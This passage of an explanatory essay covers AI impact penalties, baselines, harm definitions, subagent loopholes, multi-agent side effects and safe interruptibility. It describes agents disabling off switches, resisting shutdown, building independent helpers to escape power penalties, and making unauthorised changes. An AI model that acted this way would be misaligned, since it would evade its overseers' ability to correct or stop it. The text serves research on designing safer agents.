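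- **Switched off for one step.** Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op itself as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for the current step.

Never deploying the agent, having it always choose the no-op, and switching it off for one step hardly differ in a gridworld, but they do for the humanoid on its stepladder. If nobody ever deployed the robot, it is still in its crate, and perhaps a person is up the ladder instead. If it always chooses the no-op, it stands or collapses, depending on whether its actions are target angles or torques. Switching it off for one step could mean that the learned controller sends no command for a fiftieth of a second. The effect then depends on how the engineers built the motor drives. A drive that receives no command might hold the last target angle, return to the standing posture, or stop powering the joint. Sending no command is different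 from sending a command of zero, and only the zero command is in the agent's action set.

"Never deployed" still requires someone to specify what was not deployed, although it looks like the safest choice because it does not mention actions. If an engineer installs a new learned controller on a robot that already had an old one, the old controller would climb the ladder in the world without the new controller, but nothing would climb it in the world without the robot.

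### A car on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues point out a weakness of stepwise inaction. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would result in a crash. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task that requires a sustained series of actions and causes harm if the agent suddenly stops.

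If an agent driving a car does nothing, whether the car crashes depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. A lane-keeping program might do most of the steering on a bend. The program stops steering if it is part of the agent, but keeps the car on the road if it is part of the environment.

A model with three states shows how much this matters: I (driving, coffee intact), S (driving, coffee spilled) and C (crashed). From I the car can reach all three. From S it can reach only S and C, because spilled coffee does not return to the cup. From C it can only stay in C. Assume this holds under both boundaries, so an agent whose lane-keeping belongs to the environment can still override it and leave the road. The car is in I, the agent acts, and the designer computes undiscounted relative reachability against the stepwise baseline, counting gains as well as losses.

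If lane-keeping is part of the agent, the baseline is C. When the agent has kept the car in I, the present state can reach I and S and the baseline can reach neither, while both can reach C. The penalty is

(|0 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |1 − 1|) / 3 = 2/3

The other entries follow in the same way.

| State after the agent's action | Lane-keeping in the agent (baseline C) | Lane-keeping in the environment (baseline I) |
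| --- | --- | --- |
| I: driving, coffee intact | 2/3 | 0 |
| S: driving, coffee spilled | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C: crashed | 0 | 2/3 |

When lane-keeping is part of the agent, the ranking reverses, so crashing incurs no penalty and driving normally incurs the largest penalty.

The task reward will presumably deter the agent from crashing, since a crashed car can't reach its destination. The coffee is a better test, because impact penalties are meant to cover what the designer forgot to put into the reward. For a trip of 100 steps and a penalty weight β of 0.3, if lane-keeping is part of the agent, the total penalty is 0.3 × 2/3 × 100 = 20 for driving with the coffee intact and 10 for driving with it spilled from the first step. This gives the agent good reason to tip over the cup. If lane-keeping is part of the environment, there is no penalty for keeping the cup intact, and spilling it incurs a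 single penalty of 0.1.

Counting only losses, as in the original relative reachability, removes the incentive to spill but provides no other incentive in its place. No state can be worse than a crash, so all three penalties are 0 when lane-keeping is part of the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe this result. Counting only losses also led their agent to disable its off switch, which puts a designer in an awkward position.

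Rollouts do not help. If doing nothing leads to a crash within one step, every rollout reaches C almost at once, so the present state and the baseline differ only in the first term of the sum. The penalties for I, S and C become 2/3, 1/3 and 0 multiplied by 1 − γ, which is about 0.07, 0.03 and 0 at γ = 0.9. Their order is the same, but they are all close to zero. If the environment includes lane-keeping, the rollouts stay in whichever state they start from, and the penalties do not change.

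The starting-state baseline does not use a no-op, so it gives 0, 1/3 and 2/3 under both boundaries if the trip begins in I. Its drawback is that it can give the agent an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a better inaction policy, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that does not depend on the task. In this model, following the road produces the same baseline as moving lane-keeping into the environment, so the designer has redrawn the boundary only for computing the baseline.

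### What people expected

Another alternative compares the outcome with what people expected the agent to do, rather than with inaction. This has some intuitive appeal, because people expect other motorists to drive normally, and they notice little impact when that happens but a great deal if someone passes out at the wheel. Under stepwise inaction, every motorist would constantly be having an enormous impact on every other just by staying conscious.

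In the coffee example, this baseline is I whether or not lane-keeping is part of the agent. Passengers expect to stay on the road with their coffee in the cup, regardless of which program does the steering.

Krakovna replied that this baseline is also a counterfactual, since someone has to model what would have happened if events had matched the expectation. It also requires a lot of information from people, which may not be available. A person can be surprised by an action and still feel that it was predictable. One could instead compare the motorists' driving with a world in which they never left the garage. But the roads in that world are always empty, so anyone stuck behind another car would have to count the lost chance to speed as an impact. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, because a life is not divided into episodes.

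Both sides of this exchange accepted that expectations are more useful for explaining what people find impactful than as a penalty in a program, which seems right for now. Using an expectation removes the agent's boundary from the baseline, but it requires people to have a view about every outcome that matters, and a designer who had all those views could have written them into the reward. The boundary would also remain in the deviation measure, which would still contain a maximum over the agent's policies.

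### Harm and default actions

Research on causal definitions of harm has run into the same difficulty. Impact penalties such as relative reachability measure what the agent can do, whereas harm concerns the person affected and so might seem to depend less on the agent.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparison with a default action ā:

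h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the agent's action, x is the circumstances, y is the outcome, and U is the utility of the person affected. The sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. As in relative reachability, the "max" discards cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default action.

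Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but the expected harm differs. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived.

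Suppose a doctor gives no treatment. The harm is 0 by definition if the default is no treatment, and 0.3 if the default is treatment 1, since half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those. Richens and colleagues think both answers are correct, for different people. A passing stranger who does nothing fails to benefit the patient, while a doctor who does nothing when guidelines call for treatment 1 does harm. Richens and colleagues say the default need not be "do nothing", but they offer no general method for choosing it. They think a question about harm, like a question about whether a drug is effective, is incomplete until someone names the comparison.

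Relying on someone to name the default action is reasonable in a court or a clinical trial, where somebody is present to do so, but less reasonable for a program. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI system should maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm relative to the default action, and λ is a weight. This has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty, and the default action serves as the no-op. If the agent is a car on a bend, "keep the current lane" and "send no steering command" are both candidates, and which of them is available depends on which parts of the car count as the agent.

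In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to avoid default actions by using a default utility instead, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably count on. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below the default utility and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, one may hold some other facts as they actually were while imagining the alternative. The harm is strict if the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

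In their example, an autonomous car finds a stationary vehicle in its path, 8 seconds away. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. The utilities are 0.5 for this outcome, 0 for hitting the stationary vehicle and 1 for no injury, with the default utility set to 1.

Suppose the manufacturer has restricted the car to two options, doing nothing and steering into the fence. Then the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If we add "alert Bob" as a third option and assume he is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the disagreement, but they consider it an advantage that their definition shows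 exactly where it lies.

Replacing the default action with a default utility removed one place where the agent's boundary enters the definition. The boundary still affects the action set, because the definition compares what the agent did with what else it could have done. If the alarm is a separate system that the steering program cannot trigger, the steering program had two options and the car as a whole had three.

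Each group has counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a very rare and severe allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is 0, although the medicine plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that for this question the default should be no treatment. Their counterexample is a drowning soldier whose officer does not swim out to help. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not, so he dies either way. The definition of Beckers and colleagues still implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets the user hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. Neither objection is fatal, but both show that the verdict depends heavily on choices the definitions leave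 to the user.

### Making and allowing

Moral philosophers have a much older version of the problem. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, which makes sense only if the two differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the tests philosophers have proposed for telling them apart, several of which correspond closely to the definitions of inaction above.

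One test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed, which resembles "never deployed". Shelly Kagan's counterexample is a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, but the king still only let him die. Another test is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been absent. Frances Howard-Snyder describes a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if the officer is off sick. The prisoner would have died anyway, but the officer still killed him. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline has the same gap, because it does not penalize an agent for damage that another system would have done in its place.

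Alan Donagan's test is closer to the no-op. He considers what would have happened in "the course of nature" if the agent had not exercised any agency at the time. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, explains this as the world running as it would have done if the person had been "asleep or on autopilot". Being asleep and being on autopilot amount to much the same thing for a human being, but for a car on a bend they are the two different cases in the columns of the table above.

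Bennett's own test for whether someone made an outcome happen or allowed it holds the surroundings fixed and considers every way the person could have moved at that moment. Staying still is one of those movements, and the test doesn't treat any of them as a no-op. In one of Bennett's examples, a vehicle is standing on a slope above a cliff and a man pushes it over the edge. Only a tiny proportion of his possible movements would have led to the crash, so he made it happen. In the other, the vehicle is already rolling and he fails to put a rock in its way. Nearly all of his possible movements would have led to the crash, so he allowed it. The test gives no answer if the movements that would have led to the crash and those that wouldn't are close in number.

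Staying still has no special status under Bennett's test. Bennett imagines a man, Henry, in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If Henry keeps perfectly still for two minutes, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit. Almost any movement would prevent that, so under the test Henry makes the circuit close by not moving. Many philosophers find this absurd. It seems less absurd for a humanoid robot, which has to actively balance to stand still.

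Donagan and Bennett disagree about involuntary movements that a person could suppress. Suppose the man beside the standing vehicle feels a jerk coming on that will push it over the edge, and he chooses not to suppress the jerk. Under Donagan's test, he allowed the crash, because it would have happened without any exercise of his agency. Under Bennett's, he made it happen, because few movements would have had that effect. In the terms used for robots, Donagan places the man's reflexes in the environment, while Bennett counts whatever his body does as his conduct. Bennett thinks that people's intuitions waver over such cases, and concludes that both tests capture part of the ordinary distinction between making and allowing.

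There are infinitely many possible movements, so saying that most of them would have led to a result requires a way to measure sets of movements. Bennett proposes that two descriptions of movement cover equally large sets if they are equally specific about space and time. Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, objects that this can give contradictory answers. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" are equally specific, but there may be many more ways of moving the whole body that lower the head than raise it.

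Woollard's replacement starts from a numbered list of the muscles under the agent's direct control. A movement is a set of curves, one for each muscle, showing how the muscle's length changes over time. The distance between two movements depends on the squared differences between their curves. One set of movements is larger than another if covering it takes more balls of the same small radius, however small the radius. This is a proper measure, and it gives the word "most" a definite meaning. But to list the muscles, someone must first decide where the agent's body is and which parts of it the agent controls directly. Sutton and Barto count an animal's muscles as part of its environment, so there would be no such list if the boundary were drawn their way.

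The number of movements available to the agent also matters. Woollard discusses an objection about a man who is almost completely paralysed and can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it down further. Either press calls a nurse. Two of his three possible movements have that result, so Bennett's test appears to class calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard thinks a more careful account of which movements are possible would answer the objection.

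For the car on the winding road, Bennett's test gives opposite answers depending on whether lane-keeping is part of the agent, just as relative reachability did. If it is part of the agent, the agent's possible movements are steering angles, nearly all of which take the car off the road, so an agent that crashes has merely allowed the crash. If lane-keeping is part of the environment, nearly everything the agent can do leaves the car in its lane, so an agent that crashes has made the crash happen.

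Bennett came close to this problem in an example about money. A donor learns that his accountant is about to sign over a thousand dollars of his to a village in need, and tells the accountant not to. If we count the ways the donor could have moved his body, he has deprived the village of the money, because only a few specific movements would have stopped the payment. If we instead count the things he might do with a thousand dollars, such as buying bonds or building a swimming pool, he has only failed to give, like anyone else who keeps their money. Bennett found the second way of counting natural but could not turn it into a general rule. The accountant is in the same position as the lane-keeping program, since both will carry on unless someone intervenes. The donor stopped a gift if the accountant counts as part of his surroundings, but not if the accountant counts as part of him, because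 then no gift was under way.

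## Do the machines an agent builds count as part of it?

The accountant and the lane-keeping program were already at work, but a capable agent could also build a subagent, something new that acts by itself. Suppose a cleaning robot builds another robot, switches it on and then stands still for the rest of the day. Attainable utility is the most reward that the cleaning robot could collect, so the new robot's abilities affect it only if they change what the cleaning robot could bring about.

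Linguists call words such as "I" and "here" indexical because what they refer to depends on who is speaking. Naiff and Goel apply the term to impact measures, and it fits, because a measure of what one agent could do can be low even when other machines could do a great deal. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) works out when this happens.

### The red button

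Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. The blue button gives a task reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. The red button gives an auxiliary reward in the same way, and the impact penalty depends on how much of that auxiliary reward the agent could collect. The agent starts eight steps from the red button. Armstrong doesn't specify a discount factor, but if it is 0.9, the agent's attainable utility at the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

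Under the inaction baseline, the comparison value stays at 0.43, because nothing in this world changes if the agent does nothing. If the penalty counts only gains in attainable utility, the agent can go anywhere at least eight steps from the red button without penalty. One step from the button, its attainable utility is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47.

Now suppose the agent is at its starting place and a helper robot it built is one step from the red button. The helper takes no orders and will not press the button. The agent's quickest way to get the button pressed is still to walk there, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and the penalty is 0. If the designer had taken the maximum over the policies of both robots, the attainable utility would be 0.9, because the helper could press the button on its next step, and the penalty would be 0.47.

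The helper goes uncounted only because the agent has given up control of it. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", shouting would be the agent's best policy for the auxiliary reward. The agent's attainable utility would then be 0.9, even if it never gave the order. An obedient robot is therefore counted through the orders the agent could give, without anyone having to declare it part of the agent. The same is true of Bennett's accountant, whom the donor could stop with an instruction.

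| Situation | Agent's own value | Penalty | Joint value | Penalty if counted jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent at its starting place, no helper | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Agent one step from the red button, no helper | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Obedient helper one step from it | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Independent helper one step from it | 0.43 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

This gives the agent a reason to build a helper. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent with a heavy penalty takes a winding corridor of 28 steps instead. Discounted over 28 steps, the task reward is worth about 0.05. A helper can walk the short corridor in 9 steps, which makes the reward worth about 0.39. Building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 steps and incurs little penalty.

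The penalty still discourages the helper from actually pressing the red button. If the only route to the blue button runs over the red one, the helper will press the red button on its way, and the agent could collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The agent's attainable utility therefore rises as the helper approaches, and the penalty rises with it. This is a weaker restraint than the one on the agent, which is penalized for merely being able to get the red button pressed. The difference seriously weakens a measure meant to limit power.

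### Gains, losses and standing still

Penalties on losing power work better. In another layout, the agent starts 15 steps from the red button. To make a helper that can move, the agent has to give it the agent's own legs. The agent can then no longer reach the button, so its attainable utility falls from about 0.21 to 0, and it is penalized by that amount. It can avoid the penalty if the helper will obey an order to press the button, but in that case the agent has not given up its power.

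Armstrong shows that this holds generally. An agent and a helper acting together can achieve at least as much as the agent can while the helper follows a fixed program. The pair therefore loses no more ability than the agent alone, so limiting the agent's loss also limits the pair's. For the same reason, the pair may gain far more ability than the agent alone, so limiting the agent's gain does not limit the pair's.

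| What the penalty counts | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses only, as in the original relative reachability | Largely holds | Zero whenever the agent does nothing |
| Gains only | Mostly fails | Zero whenever the agent does nothing |
| Both, as in attainable utility | Largely holds for losses, mostly fails for gains | Zero whenever the agent does nothing |

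The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, fails for a different reason. Turner and colleagues counted it as an advantage that "not acting incurs zero penalty". If the agent does nothing, the present state and the baseline state are the same, including whatever the helper has done. Once the helper is running, the agent can therefore avoid any further penalty by doing nothing, even if the helper breaks every vase in the building. Only the steps spent building the helper can add to the penalty, and Armstrong argues that they may add nothing.

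An independent helper undermines the penalty on gains, but dropping that penalty would bring back an older problem, the agent's resistance to shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, the version of their agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while the version also penalised for gains left it alone.

These are toy cases, and a real penalty might use dozens of auxiliary reward functions, each adding a condition the helper would have to meet. Armstrong concedes this but replies that a capable agent would also have many more actions to choose from. The helper also wouldn't have to reduce the penalty to zero, only below what the agent would incur by doing the task itself.

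Another objection is that building uses up parts. If much of an agent's attainable utility comes from what it could build, spending the parts on one independent helper lowers its attainable utility under many auxiliary functions, and those losses count as impact. This objection is good where parts are scarce but much weaker for software, which an agent can copy using almost no resources.

Armstrong regards the helper as only the clearest case of a more general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so removing some of the agent's own options can lower it. A robot that could not turn while walking could go straight past the red button without ever being able to step on it, so its attainable utility would not rise and it would incur no penalty. A robot that could turn would be penalized for taking the same path.

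### A programmed robot and a rolling rock

The obvious repair is to take the maximum over the policies of the agent and all its subagents. This requires a rule for what counts as a subagent, which the designer must write before the subagent exists.

Armstrong objects that the helper need not be clever. It could be a machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder that the agent has set rolling past the red button. Including the boulder in the joint maximum would require working out what would happen if it "decided to go south instead", which makes no sense. The laws of physics determine both paths, through the boulder's momentum and the machine's program, and neither will in fact turn south.

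Suppose an agent builds a robot and also dislodges a stone on a hillside. If the designer counts both as part of the agent, the agent is penalised for everything the stone could do if it could choose its actions. Excluding both leaves the robot uncounted. Simple rules for separating them do not work well either. For example, a rule that includes anything with a processor would include a thermostat and miss a clockwork machine.

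The argument is sound as far as physics goes, but it also applies to the agent itself, whose program determines its behaviour just as the helper's does. The formula takes a maximum over the agent's policies only because the designer has left the agent's policy unspecified, much as a modeller does with a decision variable in a causal influence diagram. A designer could leave a known helper's policy unspecified too. The difficulty is writing a rule in advance that determines whether each object the agent might make or set in motion counts as part of the agent.

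A rule broad enough to cover every independent machine might also cover people. The attainable utility formula treats an independent helper the same way as a human bystander. For bystanders this was deliberate, since Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to let people respond to what the agent does.

A commenter on Armstrong's post considered removing the comparison with inaction, so that the penalty would depend directly on how much auxiliary reward was attainable. The commenter expected the agent would then try to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. Turner disagreed, saying that if the agent could observe the whole state of the world, it would only stop people from actually pursuing that goal. Even that interference would be strange behavior for a safety measure to encourage.

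The same commenter compared the problem to parenthood. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. The commenter concluded that a robust impact measure would have to include specific facts about its environment.

### Turner's experiments and replies

Turner replied that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments, and that responsibility was "a red herring" in impact measurement.

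The experiments behind the first reply began with the five small gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*. One contained the off switch, another the vase on a belt and a third the box near a corner, all of which Krakovna and colleagues also used. In one of the remaining two, the agent had to avoid bumping into a person. In the other, it had to avoid stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The full method combined the stepwise baseline, a penalty on gains as well as losses, and inaction rollouts. It achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time, and every altered version failed at least one test. For example, the agent blocked the pallet when the baseline was the starting state. An ordinary learner without a penalty failed three of the five tests. None of the gridworlds contained anything the agent could use to build another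 robot.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test, with a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in these environments for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agents could move, do nothing, or create or destroy cells, and they earned reward for tasks such as adding grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells, but the side-effect score measured how far their final pattern differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

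The penalty used a single auxiliary reward function. It came from a neural network trained to compress what the agent saw into one number, so it contained no information about which side effects mattered. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
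| Add cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Add cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Add cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

This is good evidence that one simple penalty can work in a world with billions of states, although the benefit varied considerably between tasks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did not assume or model the presence of another agent, so the result is not evidence about subagents.

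SafeLife would be a good place to look for the effect. Every pattern in it follows the same local cell rules, and the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, so its physics does not distinguish a machine from a rock. The green-cell score compares the state of the world with what would have happened without the agent, so it would also register damage by a helper that the penalty had missed. *SafeLife 1.0* anticipates using the environment for several agents at once.

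Turner's remark about responsibility rests on a distinction between an idea and the formulas meant to express it. The idea is that an agent should pursue its task without gaining power. On this view, an agent that does not gain power will not cause a catastrophe, so nobody has to trace which distant effects are its fault. Turner counts an agent's copying itself as a gain in power, which the idea rules out. But a formula that measures only the original agent's power may show no gain if the copy is independent, so someone still has to decide whose power to count.

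### A revised penalty

Turner accepted that the formula had loopholes, and in 2020 proposed replacing the auxiliary functions with the agent's own task reward. An agent wants power because power helps with its task, so the penalty should apply when the agent becomes better able to do that task. A helper could keep an unrelated auxiliary value constant while the agent became more powerful. It could not do the same with the task reward without holding back the agent's ability to do its task. In its final form the penalty is

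λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Here V is the attainable utility of the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is the state after the chosen action and s″ is the state after a no-op. Q(s, no-op) is the value of doing nothing for one step and acting optimally afterwards, and λ is a weight. The numerator includes only gains in future ability, so the agent can collect an immediate reward without penalty. The denominator is what the agent loses by pausing for a step. Dividing by this loss keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful and each further gain becomes smaller.

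In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with the original penalty and no rollouts disabled the switch at any weight up to 1. With the revised penalty, it did so only at weights up to 0.125.

The revision no longer covers ordinary side effects. If a robot is rewarded for crossing a room, breaking a vase does not make it better at crossing, so the breakage is not penalized. By then Turner was mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by power-seeking agents, but critics objected that an impact measure should also protect the vase.

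The revised penalty also still compares the agent's action with a no-op. Suppose an independent helper is nine steps from the blue button and walking towards it, while the agent stands still. The attainable utility of the task reward rises from 0.39 to 0.9 over the next eight steps, because the agent only has to wait. At each step, s′ and s″ are the same state, so the numerator is 0. If waiting is the agent's best option, the denominator is also 0, and under Turner's rule the agent should then do nothing.

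Turner acknowledged this problem and broadly agreed with Armstrong's argument that it stemmed from an agent's ability to restrict its own later actions. Turner expected a better design to solve it, since earlier objections to attainable utility had been fixable. That may be right, but none of the changes up to then had resolved this objection.

### What counts as one agent when language models delegate

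Few robots can assemble other robots, but language models now routinely hand work to other language models. Developers and researchers draw the boundary of an agent in several ways.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) counts a language model and the software around it as the agent, including, for example, a program that takes screenshots and feeds them back to the model. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent more narrowly, as the component that plans or controls, and treats applications such as Calendar and Mail as "execution endpoints" outside it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) characterises each agent by its model, role, tools, connections to other agents and initial tasks. In its experiments, nine copies of one model are nine agents because each has its own conversation and the copies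 do not share their reasoning.

*Token Coherence* (2026) reports that the software libraries LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel all represent agents as nodes in a graph of computations. Developers using these libraries therefore decide what counts as an agent when they choose what to make a node.

These definitions work well enough for building software, but they differ on what counts as a side effect. Suppose a manager model gives a coder model a task and the coder overwrites a file. If the manager is the agent, its action was to send a message and the lost file is a change in its environment, but if the team is the agent, overwriting the file was its action.

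Armstrong's analysis suggests that the choice matters less when the coder does whatever the manager asks, because the manager's attainable utility then includes what the coder can do. In Srinivasan and colleagues' basic team, however, the manager cannot message the coders directly after assigning their tasks, so from then on each coder is more like the independent helper in the gridworld.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) argues that safety rules must cover the whole graph, including tools, because harm can occur before the final answer. It also notes that failures are hard to attribute to particular components. Impact penalties do not yet cover the whole graph. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies an attainable-utility-style penalty to language-model agents, but it still compares one agent's proposed action with a designated baseline action, such as deferring.

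### Side effects across a team

Researchers have measured side effects mostly in agents working alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) examines coding agents that complete the task but also make unauthorised changes, and calls this "harmful success".

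Testing agents one at a time can miss harm they cause together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. This leaks the payroll data, even though each step looks ordinary on its own.

Their system therefore checks every action just before it takes effect, using a record of the session that no agent controls. On a benchmark of 1,220 cases, it caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 2% of safe ones. It covers only actions that pass through the channels it monitors, so it would miss a helper acting through another channel. Its verdicts also depend on rules about what is allowed, not on how much the agents have changed the world.

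Two studies have compared teams with single agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 tasks in which the systems acted as a consultancy or a software team. The teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethical standards. Transcripts suggested that agents given a narrow part of a problem lost sight of constraints on the whole problem.

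Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the cause. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by a team of one manager and eight coders than for programs written by a single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a task about recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

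In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. A statistical analysis attributed 84% of the single agent's advantage to those three behaviours. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority to change any file for safety reasons. These results show that how a team divides responsibility can affect how much harm it does. They do not refute Turner, whose remark about responsibility concerned how to measure impact.

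Both studies measured how well a team's product met safety or ethical standards. Neither compared the state of the world with a baseline, or tested whether an agent with an impact penalty would shift its side effects to a helper.

The closest thing to an impact penalty for a team comes from robotics. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider warehouse robots that are harmless individually but block a corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor, which already has a model of the side effects, computes a joint penalty P and divides it among the robots. Robot i's share is

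P · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, where bᵢ = ½ (Pmax + P − Pᵢ)

Pmax is the largest possible joint penalty, and Pᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its own load. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose two robots block the corridor, and P and Pmax are both 10. One could have cleared the corridor by carrying a smaller box, so its b is 10, while the other could have done nothing about the blockage, so its b is 5. Their shares are then 6.7 and 3.3.

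The whole team shares the penalty, but each robot's share depends on what that robot could have changed. The list of robots is fixed in advance. Suppose one of five listed robots builds a sixth, which takes no orders and blocks the corridor by itself. If none of the five can now move it, every b is 5 and each robot's share of the penalty is 2, so the robot that built the sixth is penalized no more than the four that had nothing to do with it.

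## What does an agent include when it is interrupted or shut down?

A designer can model an interruption, such as someone pressing a robot's stop button, as an event in the robot's environment or as a change in the robot itself. If the robot learns from experience, this choice can affect what it learns to do about the button.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If these interruptions count as part of the task, carrying boxes earns only 0.5 on average and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer cares more about the boxes outside. For the same reason, another robot might learn to disable its stop button.

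Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. An interruption scheme has three parts. The function I(h) says how likely an interruption should be after a history h of actions and observations. The interruption policy π_INT says what the agent then does, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often the interruption takes effect. The agent takes action a with probability

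θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

where π is the base policy, which the agent is still learning. The person who presses the button stays in the environment. I and θ describe what happens once the button has been pressed, and Orseau and Armstrong say explicitly that they are "part of the agent and not of the environment".

A base policy is safely interruptible if interruptions do not stop it from becoming as good as the best policy for the original, uninterrupted task. More exactly, let h be the history that the agent has produced up to time t while being interrupted. Let V(π*, h) be the value of following the best uninterrupted policy from then on, and V(π, h) the value of following the base policy. Safe interruptibility requires that

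V(π*, h) − V(π, h) → 0 as t grows

for any I and any interruption policy, with some schedule of θ that rises towards 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero. The agent may be interrupted many times, but in the long run it acts as if this would never happen again.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead examines when an agent's best policy is to let a person switch it off. The agent has a reason to allow this because it accounts for the possibility that its estimate of what is useful may be wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's agent needs no such reason because the interruption does not depend on its consent.

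### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

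Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside. Ignoring later rewards, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so its target for "go outside" is γ whether or not it rains. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot takes next, so its target is γ on dry days but 0 on wet days, when that action is to stop. Sarsa therefore learns the value of going outside when the robot is interrupted half the time.

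Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite world where every state can be reached from every other, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. In their Safe Sarsa, the next action a′ used in the update target comes from the base policy, even if the interruption policy chose the action the agent takes next.

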